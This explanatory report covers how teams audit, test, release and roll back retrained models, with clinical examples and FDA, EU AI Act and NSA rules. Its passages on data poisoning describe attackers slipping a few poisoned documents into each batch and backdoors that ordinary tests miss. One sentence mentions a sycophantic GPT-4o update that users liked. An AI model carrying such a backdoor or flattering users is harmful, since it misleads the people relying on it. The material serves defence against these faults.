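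Withholding a prediction is sometimes safer than giving one. Bilionis and colleagues withheld up to 5% of predictions, for the patients who least resembled those in the training data, and left these cases to clinicians. This generally made the remaining predictions more accurate and stable. But some groups got less help from the model. The system withheld more than a tenth of predictions for 8.4% of patients from lower-income families, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income families.

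### When an old answer should not survive

Preserving old answers can also preserve old errors. If the new version in the example copied the old one completely, it would recover the 40 lost answers but give up the 90 gains, returning to 800 correct answers. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter could pass on the old model's biases, but they did not test for this. Their argument for keeping mistakes consistent is reasonable when a user has learned to correct for them, but consistency does not help a patient who receives the same wrong risk estimate from each version.

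Selective methods reduce this danger only if the labels are right. If the old model learned annotators' repeated mistakes, as LayoutLMv3 did, and the test contains the same mistakes, a correct answer from the new version is counted as a negative flip. A remedy that relies on those labels would train the new version to repeat the mistake. Drift causes a similar problem. When users tire of a newsletter, a filter that starts marking it as spam is right, but the change counts as a new error under last year's labels.

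A person should therefore read the flips before anyone tries to remove them. The example has only 40. If 10 of them have wrong or outdated labels, the new version has lost only 30 correct answers, and removing all 40 flips would add 10 errors.

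## What should be checked before a retrained model is released?

Each check on a new model can detect only some faults, so a careful team uses several. Suppose a hospital retrains its model for estimating which emergency patients will need a bed every month. Each time, the team collects and audits the new data, trains a new version and compares it with the old one. It then runs the new version without showing staff its predictions, releases it to a few users and keeps everything it would need to restore the old version.

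### Data intake, audit and training

The team starts by copying October's records to storage that nobody can edit and calculating a cryptographic hash of each file. The hashes will reveal later changes to the files but not faults already in them. The copies also let the team repeat a training run and look up which model versions were trained on a faulty record.

The team then audits the new records for wrong labels and poisoned items, and compares the batch with the original source to find copying errors. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability*, describe one such error at a hospital in Sichuan, China. Their model predicts whether samples of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that can cause severe infections, resist carbapenems, an important group of antibiotics. For 287 samples, one exported file listed an enzyme that breaks down carbapenems,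 although drug tests had found these samples susceptible. The entries were absent from the laboratory's primary records, and the researchers traced them to a data-saving error. The error changed no labels because the researchers had taken the labels from the drug tests. If they had relied on the enzyme entries instead, they would have mislabelled 12% of the 2,399 samples.

Comparing records with their source won't reveal errors in the original judgement. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes an update to a model that predicts delirium in intensive care. Diagnosing delirium is partly subjective, and the model's predictions could have influenced the staff who diagnosed it, so they made their assessments without seeing the predictions.

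The team should also search the whole training set for poisoned documents, because they can build up over many batches. An attacker who needs 250 could add about five a week for a year, too few to stand out in any one batch.

During training, the team records the code, settings and random seed. Training several copies with different seeds shows how much the results vary by chance, but it can't reveal a fault in the data they all share.

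### Does more frequent intake let in more poison?

Suppose each intake has a 1% chance of letting poison through, whatever its size, and the intakes are independent. The chance that at least one of n intakes lets poison through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Over a year, this comes to 41% for weekly retraining (n = 52) and 11% for monthly retraining (n = 12). The assumption fits risks that arise each time a team collects data, such as a careless import.

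The risk may instead depend on the volume of data, for example if the poison is scattered among users' posts. A monthly batch contains about 4.3 times as much data as a weekly one, so if each week's data carries a 1% risk, each monthly batch carries a risk of 1 − 0.99^(52/12), or about 4.3%. Over a year, the risk is 41% for both monthly and weekly retraining. Retraining less often then only delays the poison, which helps if someone discovers the attack in the meantime.

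If the risk is the same for each intake, an audit that stopped 77% of the poisoned batches would reduce the yearly chance of poisoning under weekly retraining from 41% to 11%, about the same as switching to monthly retraining without the audit. The 1% risk per intake is only an illustration, and a real team would struggle to estimate its own figure. If its audits have never found poison, there may be none, or the audits may be missing it.

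### Comparing the old and new versions

The team runs the retrained model and the current one on the same recent cases, which neither has trained on. It compares their overall scores, then looks at the cases where only one model is right, because only these can show which is more accurate.

In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the new version gained 90 right answers and lost 40. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of the 130 changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The team would expect about 65 gains, give or take 11, so 90 is strong evidence of an improvement.

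The same calculation is less conclusive for small subgroups. Suppose the new version gets six infant cases wrong that the old version got right, and corrects two that the old version got wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, at least six of the eight changes would be for the worse about 14% of the time. This is weak evidence of harm, but a clinician should read the six cases before the release.

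Some failures should almost never happen, such as a chat model helping with a dangerous request. Suppose a new version passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a retrained model passes all 300 of its tests, the team can rule out only failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, because a model with a 1% failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. At that rate, the model would fail about 100 times in 10,000 uses. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. If only 30 of the 300 tests concern a particular subgroup, the failure rate for that subgroup could be almost 10%.

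The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Testing 300 rewordings of one request provides much less information than testing 300 different requests. Even a million ordinary tests can miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

### Silent running, limited release and rollback

In a silent run, the new version receives live data alongside the old one, but nobody sees its predictions. This can reveal faults that a stored test set doesn't contain. For example, the error log that Faust and colleagues kept at the Mayo Clinic includes model errors after an upgrade to the hospital's record system in 2021. In 2023, an unintended change to the data format caused another error.

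A silent run can also measure accuracy on the newest patients, but the team has to wait for their outcomes. Feng and colleagues suggest tracking a related outcome that arrives sooner, such as survival after 5 days instead of 30. The old version still influences treatment during the silent run, so the outcomes may not be a fair test of either version. The run also can't show how doctors will respond to the new predictions.

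A limited release, for example to one ward, shows how people respond and limits the harm if something goes wrong, but it can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, a release to 500 users has only a 39% chance of reaching anyone affected, while a release to 3,000 has a 95% chance. Users may also fail to report a fault or even like it, as happened when OpenAI tried out its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The team should therefore decide in advance what to measure.

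To be able to roll back, the team keeps the old weights, the code that prepares the inputs, the thresholds and the frozen data. It should practise the switch, because an old model may no longer work if the format of the hospital's records has changed. It should also keep more than one old version. If the team discovers in December that August's batch contained poisoned data, every version trained since August may be affected, and the team would have to return to July's. That would lose several months of updates, but the team could then remove the poisoned data from the frozen data and train a new version.

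Rolling back a model doesn't reverse treatments that doctors chose because of the faulty version, or correct the labels that resulted, so the team should record which version each patient's doctors used. Staff also need to know when to stop relying on a model. The Mayo Clinic team used four colours of message. Blue meant normal operation, green meant a minor change in layout, yellow meant scores might be out of date, and red meant staff should not use the tool until the team had fixed it.

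### A protocol for detecting resistant bacteria

The usual tests for antibiotic resistance take 48 to 72 hours after the laboratory has grown the bacteria. Li and colleagues' model predicts resistance from measurements the laboratory already makes to identify the species, which takes minutes. They trained it on 1,766 samples from 2024 and 2025 and tested it on 633 from 2026, of which 75 were resistant. The AUROC fell from 0.909 in cross-validation on the older samples to 0.833 on the newer ones.

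They then set rules for maintaining the model:

1. A monitoring program compares predictions with the results of drug tests as they arrive. It raises an alert if recall falls below 0.55, specificity below 0.90, accuracy below 0.85 or the Matthews correlation coefficient below 0.50. This coefficient measures how well predictions match the true answers, from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance.
2. The team retrains the model every six months, and immediately after any alert.
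3. Each time, it adds the new confirmed samples to the training data, tunes the model's settings again and recalibrates its probabilities.
4. It releases the new version only if its AUROC on recent held-out samples is at least as high as the current version's.
5. It records the period that each version's training data covers.

Li and colleagues describe these rules as a reasoned procedure that they have not tested, and the six-month interval as a default.

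Using several alert measures is sensible. On the 2026 samples, a model that classified every sample as susceptible would have 88% accuracy and 100% specificity, meeting two of the four targets without detecting any resistant samples.

The release rule is weaker because it uses only the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The next table shows one model's results on the 2026 samples at two thresholds, which the researchers chose by the same statistical rule but from different data.

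| Data used to choose the threshold | Threshold | Resistant samples found (of 75) | Susceptible samples wrongly flagged (of 558) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 test samples | 0.08 | 52 | 76 |
| The earlier training samples | 0.154 | 37 | 21 |

The AUROC is 0.833 in both rows, but the model finds 15 fewer resistant samples at the threshold in the second row. That row is more realistic because a hospital has to choose a threshold before it receives the next samples. Its recall, 0.493, would have triggered an alert under the researchers' rules. The version they prepared for routine use processes the data slightly differently and had a recall of 0.64. When a team retrains and recalibrates a model, the old threshold may no longer suit it, so the release test should include recall and specificity at the threshold that staff will use.

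A model with a good AUROC can also be poorly calibrated or harm particular groups. Feng and colleagues warn that an update procedure that guarantees good results on one measure may not prevent others from getting worse, and that a better average may not benefit every group. For example, the old and new versions might each find 48 of the 75 resistant samples, but of the 15 that came from intensive care, the old version might find 12 and the new one only six. Their AUROCs could still be equal.

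The team should also set a minimum acceptable score, because a new version can outperform the current one and still be poor. If the current version's AUROC has fallen to 0.70 on recent samples, for example, a new version that scores 0.71 would pass a comparison between the two.

With so few resistant samples, chance also has a large effect on the score. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.833 runs from 0.776 to 0.885. A new version that is just as good as the current one would score lower, and so fail the test, about half the time. A team that keeps testing new candidates on the same samples may also eventually find one that passes by luck. To reduce both errors, the team can decide in advance how large a drop in score it will accept and use fresh test samples for each attempt.

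### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a manufacturer to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets manufacturers get planned changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The current version dates from August 2025.

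A plan describes the intended changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The 2024 text recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which helps detect a series of small losses. Developers should not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. The plan should also state that the manufacturer will not release a change that fails its tests unless the manufacturer can resolve the failure.

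The guidance lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including how they will detect malicious additions to or deletions from their data, how they will prevent bias if they use the same test data repeatedly, and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version.

In one hypothetical example, a manufacturer plans to retrain software that warns when intensive care patients suddenly deteriorate. It aims to reduce false alarms while keeping recall within a set margin of the original device's. If the new version achieves this and the manufacturer has followed the plan, the manufacturer can release the update without another application. If the retrained model could also predict deterioration before it begins, the manufacturer would have to apply again before advertising this ability, because the plan didn't include it.

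The guidance is advice, and manufacturers can propose another approach, but an authorised plan has more legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. However, a manufacturer may decide not to make a planned change, including retraining.

### The European Union's AI Act

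The AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment and credit scoring, as well as AI safety components in regulated products.

Article 10 requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage its data properly, including how it collects, labels and cleans the data. The training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article doesn't require perfect labels or set a maximum error rate.

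Article 15 requires developers to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate the training data or any pre-trained components. If a system continues to learn while in use, they must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A hospital that retrains on outcomes its own model has influenced faces a similar risk, even if it replaces the model only once a year.

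A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the developer did not plan for it in the first assessment. Retraining is therefore not automatically a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, the act explicitly exempts changes that the developer specified in advance and documented in the first assessment, an approach similar to the American change plans.

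Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. As White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, an amendment that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
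| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies partly to delays in preparing technical standards. Developers who follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. By October 2026, only the quality management standard had appeared, and the others were still in development. Developers therefore have no finished official standard for applying Article 10.

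### Security advice and fixed intervals

*AI Data Security*, the 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies, deals more directly with tampering. It recommends using hashes to check data in storage and in transit, and digital signatures to show who approved each revision. It also recommends keeping a signed record of where the data came from and how it has changed, which people can add to but not delete from. These measures make later tampering easier to trace, but a trusted supplier may still unknowingly sign a poisoned file. The guidance is voluntary, although a contract or a separate regulation could make its measures compulsory.

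None of these documents sets a general interval for auditing data or retraining models. The FDA asks manufacturers to state how often they expect to update a device, and accepts answers ranging from less than once a year to continuously. The AI Act requires regular review of a high-risk system's risks but doesn't define "regular". The NSA guidance recommends regular audits and updates without specifying how often. Its more specific advice ties data cleaning and repeated testing to events such as a training run or the arrival of new data.
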